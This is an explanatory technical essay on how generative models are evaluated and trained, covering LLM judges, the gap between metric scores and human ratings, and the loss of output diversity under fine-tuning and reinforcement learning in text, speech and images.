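Raters in a study usually judge answers to somebody else's question, whereas people using a product know what they wanted. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a chat service that sometimes shows two answers side by side during an ordinary conversation, then suggests that the user continue with the model whose answer they preferred. Its ranking adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, the last because people may mark down a good answer that arrives late. Products can also record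 what people do, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggested piece of code. These signals are easy to collect, but users who click may differ from those who don't.

Users notice some faults only later. A tenant may be happy with a generated letter to a landlord, then discover a month later that it cited the wrong deadline. To catch such cases, a developer can ask users after a week or a month whether they used the output, had to redo it, or regret relying on it. People who have given up on the product are less likely to reply, so the developer should try to reach them too.

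Retention, the share of users who come back, can be measured without a survey. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang et al., 2025) describes user feedback and behaviour such as retention as the gold standard for evaluating applications, but notes that these signals are often too scarce for a prototype or too slow for improving a system. Retention also depends on price, habit and whether an employer has already paid for the product, and users may keep coming back to a model because it flatters them.

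### How well do automatic substitutes track people?

Because human ratings are slow to collect, developers often use software to predict them. Researchers usually check the predictions with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the software and people rank everything in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Trained models can predict the MOS of a recording, but they are less reliable on kinds of speech that were not in their training data. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues ask researchers to label these scores "predicted MOS" because no listener gave them.

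LLM judges are more flexible, but they share some human biases. The judge in AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark used for Olmo 3, tends to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and estimates which answer the judge would choose if both were equally long. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

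Developers can also calibrate an LLM judge against experts. In *QQJ*, Veysi, Shamsinejadbabaki and colleagues (2026) had experts write a scoring guide and use it to rate a small set of outputs, then adjusted the judge to match those ratings. The judge's rank correlation with experts was 0.78 for text and 0.73 for images. For text, an existing LLM judge, G-Eval, reached 0.63, and older metrics based on overlapping phrases reached 0.31. The paper gives little detail about its experts, so other teams would need to replicate the result before anyone relied on it.

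Ryan and colleagues built AutoMetrics to infer what people value from a small number of ratings. A language model writes 17 candidate judges for a task, such as one that scores whether a product description mentions what reviewers liked. The software adds suitable metrics from a library of 48, runs up to 30 of them on outputs that people have rated, and keeps the five that best predict those ratings. Performance levelled off at about 80 rated examples.

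Ryan and colleagues report Kendall correlation, a stricter kind of rank correlation that subtracts the share of output pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. The largest reported gain over an ordinary LLM judge was 33.4 per cent, for product descriptions, although the correlations in the results table (0.382 and 0.272) imply 40 per cent. With the stronger of two underlying models, correlations across five tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.38. If there were no ties, that would mean ordering 57 to 69 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

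The choice of judge can matter as much as the method. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing them in order. Researchers often rate these models by generative perplexity, which measures how predictable their text is to another language model, usually GPT-2. Lower scores count as better. Franca and Tong wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens, starting with a comma, "the" and a full stop. Its output scored 19.6, better than all but one of the 12 trained models and not far from the 17.1 of real web text.

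Three of the four LLM judges ranked this nonsense, and the output of three similar programs, below the text of every trained model. Nine people then compared 35-word openings from the trained models and from real web text. Among the judges, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, while MiniMax-M3, which often rejected both texts, had almost none. The human ratings were rough, since they came from only 300 comparisons and placed two of the models above real text. With only 12 models, the 95 per cent interval around 0.67 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.9. Developers should therefore check a judge against human ratings on their own task before trusting it.

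### Ranking models and training them

Even a rank correlation of 0.98 shows only that a metric can rank finished models by quality. A metric used for training must also track quality as a single model changes. The table gives invented figures for a writing assistant, with readers' ratings out of 10.

| Version | LLM judge's score | Readers' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, finished | 60 | 5.0 |
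| Model B, finished | 70 | 6.0 |
| Model C, finished | 80 | 7.0 |
| Model C after 500 more steps of training on the judge's score | 85 | 6.6 |
| Model C after 1,000 more steps | 90 | 6.0 |

The correlation between score and rating is 1 across the three finished models, but −0.99 over model C's further training. Pooling all five rows gives 0.68, so a validation study that mixed them could still make the judge look like a reasonable training target.

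Finished models differ in size, data and the skill of their developers. A stronger model tends to be better at many things, so even a crude metric can rank it correctly. Within one training run, most of those differences disappear, and the score may rise because the model adds something readers don't want, such as needless headings.

Franca and Tong found a similar reversal when they gave two diffusion models more steps to refine each text. Generative perplexity improved past that of real text, while the outputs as a group moved further from real text. One model's texts became more alike, and the other's repeated more words. This happened during sampling, not training, and the distance from real text is not a human rating, but it shows that a metric can improve within a single model as its output becomes less realistic. In speech, word error rate is good at detecting words that listeners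 can't make out, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that training directly on it tends to produce a monotone.

A learned metric can also work well as an optimisation target. Ryan and colleagues used AutoMetrics to improve the prompt of an airline assistant, and the share of 25 test tasks it completed rose from 60 to 72 per cent. When they optimised against a program that checked the results directly, it rose to 68 per cent. The difference between the two methods is well within the error margins. The process rewrote the prompt without changing the model, which probably left less room to exploit flaws in the metric than reinforcement learning would have.

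### Judging sets of outputs

Ratings of single outputs can't measure distinctiveness, and their average can even be highest when a system always repeats its best output.

Measuring the variety of words within each sample doesn't solve the problem. The program that lists common tokens scored higher than real web text on a standard measure of this variety, even though all its samples were identical. The repetition showed up in a measure of overlap between samples, where the program scored 1.0 and real text scored 0.05.

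To measure repetition, researchers need to collect several answers to the same request, and answers to similar requests from different users. They can show people two of these sets side by side and ask which is more repetitive. Software can count shared phrases, but people may notice that ten stories have the same plot even when the wording differs.

### A test that would reveal a divergence

Suppose a developer suspects that reinforcement learning is making a writing assistant worse even as its reward rises. The developer saves the model at the start and five more times, the last well past the planned release point. Every saved version answers the same real user requests, which were kept out of training, with the system prompt and temperature that customers will get.

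People who do this kind of writing compare each later version's answer with the starting version's, in random order and without labels. They choose the better answer overall, then judge clarity, richness and fit separately, while an expert checks the facts. Comparing each version directly with the starting version avoids the errors in Bradley–Terry scores for closely related versions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in win rate from 60 to 55 per cent, the study needs about 1,500 independent comparisons for each version, and more if the same people vote many times. If the study runs for months, every batch should include a pair of old models to reveal any change in the raters' standards.

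The developer sets a word limit for a random half of the requests. This tests the effect of length experimentally, which style control can't do. A separate group of raters compares sets of ten answers for repetition. Some real users try the different versions, and the developer asks them a week later whether they used the text, rewrote it or regretted relying on it.

The developer decides which two later versions to compare before seeing any votes. Choosing the version with the highest win rate after the votes are in would exaggerate any later fall, because luck probably raised that win rate. The test shows a divergence if the reward rises between the two versions, the win rate against the starting version falls, and the 95 per cent interval for that fall excludes zero. If the fall disappears when answers have a word limit, padding is the likely cause. If the win rate holds steady but the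 sets of answers become more repetitive, the model's answers have become less distinctive but individually no less appealing.

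## Why do a model's texts become alike?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked each of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI 50 times to write a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. The comparison is good, and someone who received only one of these answers would have no reason to complain.

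### How alike are the texts?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,070 requests with no single right answer from real chatbot conversations for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail, and drew 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if their directions match and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

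In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models to the same request were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

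Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to different requests are a poor baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. They took answers from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Among all of Jiang's same-request pairs, 61 per cent scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The models therefore repeat ideas more than the request alone can explain, but the excess is much smaller than the gap between 0.1 and 0.8 suggests. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the different-request pairs only a reference for the scale.

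Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many in a group of a thousand people might do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human answers but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of them. The models' answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so the river example overstates how alike the models' answers usually are.

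### What the training objective rewards

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises reward − β × KL. It is possible to work out exactly what mix of answers a model would give if this training succeeded perfectly. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, π(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the reward. The objective is

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

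Now define a new set of probabilities,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J cancels π_ref and leaves

J = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL distance in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best solution. π* weights each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β).

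Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give only the highest-scoring answer, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. With the penalty, every answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats this as proof that the model can't collapse, but the probability may be too small to matter. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers directly:

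π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Suppose two stories start out equally likely and earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. If β is 0.01, as in the OLMo 2 recipe, the first story becomes about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely as the second. If β is 1, it becomes only 1.1 times as likely. The effect of a 0.1 gap depends on the scale of the rewards, but when β is small, even a slight difference can make the model choose the higher-scoring story almost every time.

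Reward models give different scores even to answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that reward models agreed less with the average rating among answers of similar quality. Some of that drop is inevitable, because narrowing the range of quality weakens any correlation. But if the differences in reward between similarly good answers are mostly noise, training will turn that noise into a strong preference for one answer.

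Equal rewards don't restore variety either. A program that checks maths answers typically gives every correct one a reward of 1, so the exponential term cancels and the probabilities of two correct solutions keep the ratio they had before training. If a model used one correct method 50 times as often as another before training, the optimal trained model still does, whatever the value of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They repeated the training at several penalty strengths, and in all but one run the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had already favoured before training. The formula doesn't predict such a complete collapse unless the original model hardly ever wrote 2, so the training procedure probably caused some of the narrowing.

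When a rare answer has a higher reward than a common one, β, the weight of the KL penalty, determines which is more likely. In one of GX-Chen's examples, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and the rare one a reward of 1. They are equally likely when β is about 0.13, and a higher β favours the common answer. The penalty keeps a model near its reference, which preserves variety only as a side effect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, and finds that the KL penalty only counteracts it.

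### A taste for familiar wording

The reward may also favour answers that were common to begin with. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias when it affects people who compare AI answers. They write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that the reference model finds probable:

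r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

leaving out a noise term that doesn't affect the result. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

Suppose a story could end in three equally good ways, and that α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The power is then 1 + 2 = 3. To get the new probabilities, we cube each original probability and divide it by the sum of the cubes, 0.160.

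| Ending | Original probability | Cubed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family reunites | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| The hero leaves town | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| The house burns down | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

The story endings are equally good, but the most familiar one now appears in almost four out of five stories. If one answer is much better than the rest, its quality can outweigh the others' familiarity. The problem is worst for requests with many good answers, such as jokes and stories. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models kept answering California or Texas.

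The researchers looked for the bias in real data using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer rated more helpful tended to be the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

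Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Predictable text may be clearer, so part of α may reflect a sensible preference, although training on that preference would still make answers more alike. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be put into the formula to calculate how much a real model's answers have narrowed.

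### Which stage of training reduces variety?

A model can lose most of its variety before it is trained on rewards or preferences. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through three versions of post-training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

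| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of the Think version's loss of diversity came during supervised fine-tuning, when it imitated about 2.3 million answers written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on answers from more sources, which restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. Preference training then removed much of what it had regained. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of data determines when the loss happens. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they include written-out reasoning, so the number of sources may not be the only cause. The two models that wrote the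 Think version's training answers had also been through post-training, and may have passed on a loss of diversity that began with the rewards used to train them.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always make a model too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures the chance that two independent answers are the same. For the three story endings above, that chance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 before sharpening and 0.64 after. Dividing a model's figure by the figure for people gives 1 if the model is as varied as people are, more than 1 if it is too uniform, and less than 1 if it is too varied.

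Skobelev and colleagues tested four small chat models. On questions from public opinion surveys, three of them had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. For programming problems, the team measured how similar two programs were instead of looking for exact matches. The ratios there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than human programmers do. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved both high and low ratios towards 1. The team also proved that the difference between the two chances can't exceed √KL, where KL is the distance from people's answers to the model's. A model that imitates its data well must therefore also copy its variety, which fits the large loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues saw after training on two teachers.

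### Variety among good answers

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Sixteen answers to the same sum will differ more if half of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements using only correct answers. Less than 10 per cent of the drop in diversity remained on one set of programming problems, while 57 to 64 per cent remained on maths and 83 per cent on tasks with exact formatting instructions.

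Preference training can even increase the variety that users care about. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, which found that preference-tuned models keep more diversity among their high-quality outputs. Suppose a base model writes 16 different poems, of which three are good, and after training it writes 16 good poems on six different ideas. The poems are more alike overall, but a reader can choose from six good ideas instead of three.

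In other cases the narrowing is a drawback. On a set of school maths problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think version's by only 0.4. The Think version was right on 93 per cent of first attempts, so it had less to gain, but its repeated attempts were also nearly identical. On questions about popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, because the models repeated the same misconception.

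Fiction has no wrong answers, so removing them cannot explain its loss of variety. The base model's 16 stories for each prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with 2.6 for the Think and Instruct versions. An LLM judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The Think version's stories became more varied in wording, as their score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but more alike in meaning. The model trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all its variety, but it beat the base model in only half of the comparisons.

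### Why scores for single texts miss the loss

The judge of those stories compared one pair at a time, so repetition across the set did not count against the trained models. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proves that this weakness affects any score that a developer calculates for each output and then averages. A system can get the highest possible average on one such score by repeating its best output. If there are two scores, it can achieve any optimal trade-off between them with at most two different outputs.

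Suppose a team scores stories for fluency and vocabulary, and wants the highest average fluency with an average vocabulary score of at least 6. Story A gets 9 for fluency and 4 for vocabulary, story B gets 5 and 8, and story C gets 6 and 6. A system that writes only story C averages 6 for fluency. A system that alternates between A and B averages 7 and still meets the vocabulary target, so the best-scoring system repeats the same two stories.

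The general proof uses the same idea. Each possible output is a point on a chart with one score on each axis. A system's average scores are a weighted average of its points, so the achievable averages fill the shape inside a string pulled tight around all the points. The best trade-offs lie on the edge of that shape, where a system can reach any position with one output or a mixture of two. A third score would raise that to three outputs, which is still hardly any variety. A more accurate judge doesn't help if it still grades outputs one at a time.

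Amin and colleagues instead had an LLM judge read eight outputs together, grade each one and sort them by content. They applied this to two diffusion language models. The newer model's generative perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times better in all eight comparisons. But the judge rated the older model's outputs higher in quality in seven comparisons and equal in the eighth, and more varied in all eight. The newer model often repeated chunks of fluent text, which lowers perplexity. The size of the difference is uncertain because each comparison used only 40 outputs per model and the judge was an LLM, not a person.

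One result of the group test goes against the sharpening explanation. When the team made the older model favour its more probable words, its outputs became better and more varied in content, although the words within each text became less varied. At the fastest setting tested, the share of unusable text fell from 13.3 to 6.6 per cent, and the usable texts in a group of eight covered about 5.7 distinct kinds of content, up from 4.7. The sampler had been producing a lot of garbled text, which can't offer readers different ideas.

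### One reader and a thousand

If a thousand people ask for the story in the earlier example, about 780 get the reunion, up from 500 before training. Each person sees only one story and may like it, so thumbs-up ratings can stay high and an A/B test can show no harm.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports a similar pattern when people did the writing. In an online experiment, some people could get ideas for a short story from a language model, and others wrote alone. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But these stories were also more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma because each writer gains from using the tool, but readers as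 a whole get a narrower range of stories.

A later experiment, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, suggests that stories can become richer but less distinctive. Stories written without AI combined an average of 3.45 genres, by GPT-4o's classification, while those for which AI did the most creative work combined 4.07. But as AI did more of the creative work, writers drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime.

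Different people also want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer brisk advice and 40 per cent prefer gentle advice. A system that can give only one answer wins most comparisons by always being brisk, but users who want gentle advice then get another brisk answer when they press "try again". Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a system that draws k separate answers and lets the user pick one. They prove that, with the right training, a random user will prefer at least one of the k answers to any rival system's single answer with probability k/(k + 1), or 80 per cent for four answers. A method designed to find the best single answer can't guarantee much more than 50 per cent, however many answers it draws, because they may all be the same.

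Users can also ask for a different style or point of view, but training may make models worse at following such requests. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions that specified no point of view. With further training, they increasingly chose it even when instructed to answer from the other side, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched that view. This training was deliberately one-sided. Commercial models learn from a broader mix, so they may lose less of this ability.

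## Do images, video and speech show the same gap?

Speech, images and video can also get worse as their scores improve, often because the scores reward stability. A synthetic voice can pronounce every word correctly and still sound flat. An image generator can give every picture the same glossy finish, and a video can have no flicker because hardly anything in it moves.

### Speech that is accurate but flat

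Developers often measure the accuracy of synthetic speech with the character error rate. They transcribe the speech automatically, count the characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to make the transcript match the intended text, and divide by the length of that text. The rate does not measure prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm and pauses that make speech expressive.

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, tested what happens when a model trains on this rate. Their starting model had learned from about 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then from 18 hours of one woman talking to customers. They applied reinforcement learning with the reward

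R = 1 / (0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_ℓ),

where

U_c = 1 − tanh(τ_c c) and U_ℓ = exp(−ℓ/τ_ℓ).

Here c is the character error rate, and ℓ is the average of −log(p) over the tokens. Both U terms equal 1 for a perfect result and shrink towards 0 as it gets worse, at rates set by the constants τ_c and τ_ℓ. R is their weighted harmonic mean, so one low term reduces it sharply. If U_c is 0.1 and U_ℓ is 0.9, R is 0.16, whereas an ordinary weighted average would be 0.42. Nothing in the formula depends directly on pitch or timing, so a flat reading can score as well as a lively one.

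The team then ran a blind listening test on 50 sentences from real call-centre conversations. In each trial, a listener heard two recordings and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow, or called it a tie. Twenty-seven people cast 596 votes on nine systems, which the team converted into Elo points. The table leaves out two of the three commercial systems, both of which scored lower than Supertone.

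| System | Character error rate (%) | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90 | 1150 |
| Trained on error rate and likelihood | 2.20 | 754 |
| Same, with a reward for matching the speaker's voice | 42.63 | 879 |
| Trained on human preferences, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| Trained on human preferences, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| Trained on human preferences, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |
| Supertone (commercial) | 2.98 | 1047 |

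Training on the error rate gave the most accurate speech but the lowest listener score. The drop of 396 points means that listeners would pick the starting model about 91 per cent of the time, too often to be chance. Measured pitch also varied less after training. However, listeners were asked about exactly the quality that the reward left out, and someone checking a bank balance by phone might care more about accuracy.

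Shin and colleagues tried to fix the monotone speech by also rewarding similarity to the speaker's voice. The new model often failed to stop after reading the text, which pushed the error rate above 40 per cent. Listeners still preferred it to the monotone model.

Direct preference optimisation on human choices worked better. In each of three rounds, people compared 200 new pairs of recordings. Shin and colleagues describe this as restoring prosody, but the training started from the original model, so it did not repair the one with the flattened voice. Only round 2 beat the original, by 40 points. That implies a win rate of 56 per cent, and each system appeared in only about 130 comparisons on average, so the difference could be luck. The experiment is strong evidence that the error-rate reward flattened the voice, but only weakly supports the claim that preference training improved on the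 original.

Error-rate rewards can also distort timing. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with Japanese, in which one written character can have several pronunciations, so speech recognition may write the right character even when the voice has mispronounced it. Basing the reward on transcripts in kana, a phonetic script, cut the error rate on the tested characters by about 26 per cent compared with an ordinary error-rate reward. Without a KL penalty, however, the kana reward more than doubled the average length of the output within a few thousand training steps, while the ordinary reward changed it only moderately.

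With β set to 0.04, recordings stayed close to their original length. Automatic scores for sound quality hardly changed, but nobody listened to the recordings for the study, so the delivery may have become flatter without anyone noticing.

The speech system SwanVoice (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Its training rewarded only correct pronunciation and similarity to the speaker's voice, yet it scored 3.81 out of 5 for expressive richness, compared with 3.42 for the best of ten open models. It also made more word and character errors than the average open model (0.172 against 0.12), even though pronunciation was one of its two rewards.

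SwanVoice had learned from expressive recordings such as radio dramas and films, and the final training penalised it for moving away from what it had learned. Li and colleagues thought it sounded more expressive after the reward training, but they published no scores from before that stage. The richness ratings came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, not from human listeners. The result shows that an automatic judge can still rate a model trained on accuracy rewards as expressive, but it doesn't show whether the rewards made the model more or less expressive.

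### Pictures that score better than photographs

Image researchers usually rank generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers called features. For each set, software calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance is

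FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better.

With a single feature, the formula becomes (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 across the real pictures. A generator with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a distance of 2.25, so FID penalises a lack of variety, unlike an average of scores for single outputs. But a generator whose pictures have feature values of only 3 and 7, in equal numbers, also has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so its distance is 0 even if most real pictures are close to 5. FID also misses any fault that doesn't affect the Inception features.

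The Inception Score uses the same network's estimates of what each picture shows:

IS = exp(average of KL(p(y|x), p(y))).

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network gives each class of object for picture x, and p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over all the pictures. The score is high when the network gives one class a high probability for each picture and the pictures cover many classes. For ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the maximum is 1,000. The calculation uses no real pictures.

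Researchers had used FID mainly to compare finished generators, because a reliable estimate takes about 50,000 pictures, far too many for each step of training. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained on FID directly by keeping running averages of the means and covariances and adjusting the generator at each step using only the latest 1,024 pictures. This cut one small generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81. Real photographs that were not in the reference set score 1.68, so by this measure the generator's pictures were more realistic than photographs. The team thought the generator's pictures looked better than before this training, but not as good as those from some generators with a worse FID.

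To stress-test the Inception-based scores, Yang and colleagues optimised them as far as they could, using a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The Inception Score rose from 255 to 660 and FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. Other early versions reached FIDs of 0.9 to 2.1 and Inception Scores of 500 to 900 and also looked poor. These judgements are the researchers' own, as their human study did not include the pictures. The high Inception Score was itself a reason for suspicion, since real photographs score only 232. A much higher score means that the generated pictures were easier for the network to classify than real ones.

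Yang and colleagues propose a broader measure, FDr⁶. It calculates the same kind of distance with six different networks, divides each by the distance for real photographs, and averages the six ratios, so real photographs score exactly 1. The table shows the team's results from training the same small generator on features from different networks.

| Networks used in training | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
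| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Inception, stress test | 2.09 | 50.66 |

Training on SigLIP2, a newer network that links pictures with text, more than doubled the FID, yet the researchers thought objects in the pictures had better structure. Training on three networks together kept nearly all of the improvement in FID and gave the best FDr⁶. The two measures therefore don't conflict much, but training on FID alone misses some of what FDr⁶ captures. The improvement in FDr⁶ is partly circular, because three of its six networks also supplied the training signal. But the distance also fell by more than half for CLIP, which wasn't used in the training.

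Seventeen people then cast 2,929 votes on pairs of picture grids. In all three families tested, they preferred generators trained on the three networks to the same generators before that training. They still preferred real photographs to the best generator's pictures.

### One look for every request

Developers also train image generators with reward models. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model called HPS-v2.1, which tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures. In one of their examples, a request for minimalism produced an oily, overworked image that still scored highly. They call the resulting loss of variety "preference mode collapse".

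To measure it, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, layouts, and kinds of light and colour. Software compares the faces in the generated portraits and estimates how much of a large collection of paintings the generated styles cover. It also measures how much object positions differ between pictures made from the same prompt, and how widely brightness, contrast and saturation vary.

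The table compares FLUX, an open image generator, with four versions of it after further training. Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and SRPO are existing training methods, and D²-Align is the team's own. All four used HPS-v2.1 as the reward. For face similarity, a lower score means the faces are more varied.

| Version | HPS-v2.1 score | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
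| FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest reward but lost three quarters of FLUX's style coverage. Twenty people compared sets of pictures from all five versions and chose the set that best showed the requested variety. For light and colour, they chose FLUX 26.7 per cent of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3 per cent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Losing this variety is worse than making the pictures less surprising, because the prompts had asked for it. Someone who requests a dark black-and-white photograph might get a bright, glossy one instead.

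D²-Align changes the reward. HPS-v2.1 turns the prompt and the picture into vectors and scores their cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture, so they looked for a shift in the prompt's vector that would do this more systematically. If e is the prompt's vector and b the shift, they calculate

e₊ = e + b and e₋ = e − b,

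rescale both to length 1, and score the picture against

ẽ = e₋ + 1.5 (e₊ − e₋).

The first stage leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts b to maximise the scores of the generator's pictures. The second holds b constant and trains the generator on the corrected reward. The first stage moves the target towards pictures that the original generator already makes, which is probably why the generator then gains less reward by drifting towards glossy pictures.

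D²-Align kept or increased variety on all four measures. In a separate test with 100 ordinary prompts, people chose its picture as the best of the five 48.2 per cent of the time. But its generator trained for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. SRPO also trained for 20 steps and kept most of its variety, so shorter training could explain part of the benefit.

One comparison suggests that differences in HPS-v2.1 score don't fully explain D²-Align's wider style coverage. When Chen and colleagues gave Flow-GRPO a second reward for matching the prompt, it had the same HPS-v2.1 score as D²-Align (0.343), but its style coverage was 0.133, about half of D²-Align's. They also report that adding the learned shift to DanceGRPO reduced its collapse.

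Other researchers have raised rewards with almost no measured loss of variety. An image generator starts from random noise, and in the fastest generators that noise and the prompt together determine the picture. Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, left such a generator unchanged and, for each of three reward models, trained a separate add-on that adjusts the noise. All three rewards rose, and two measures of how much the pictures differed from one another never fell below 97.7 per cent of their original values. With one reward model, variety increased by about 5 per cent.

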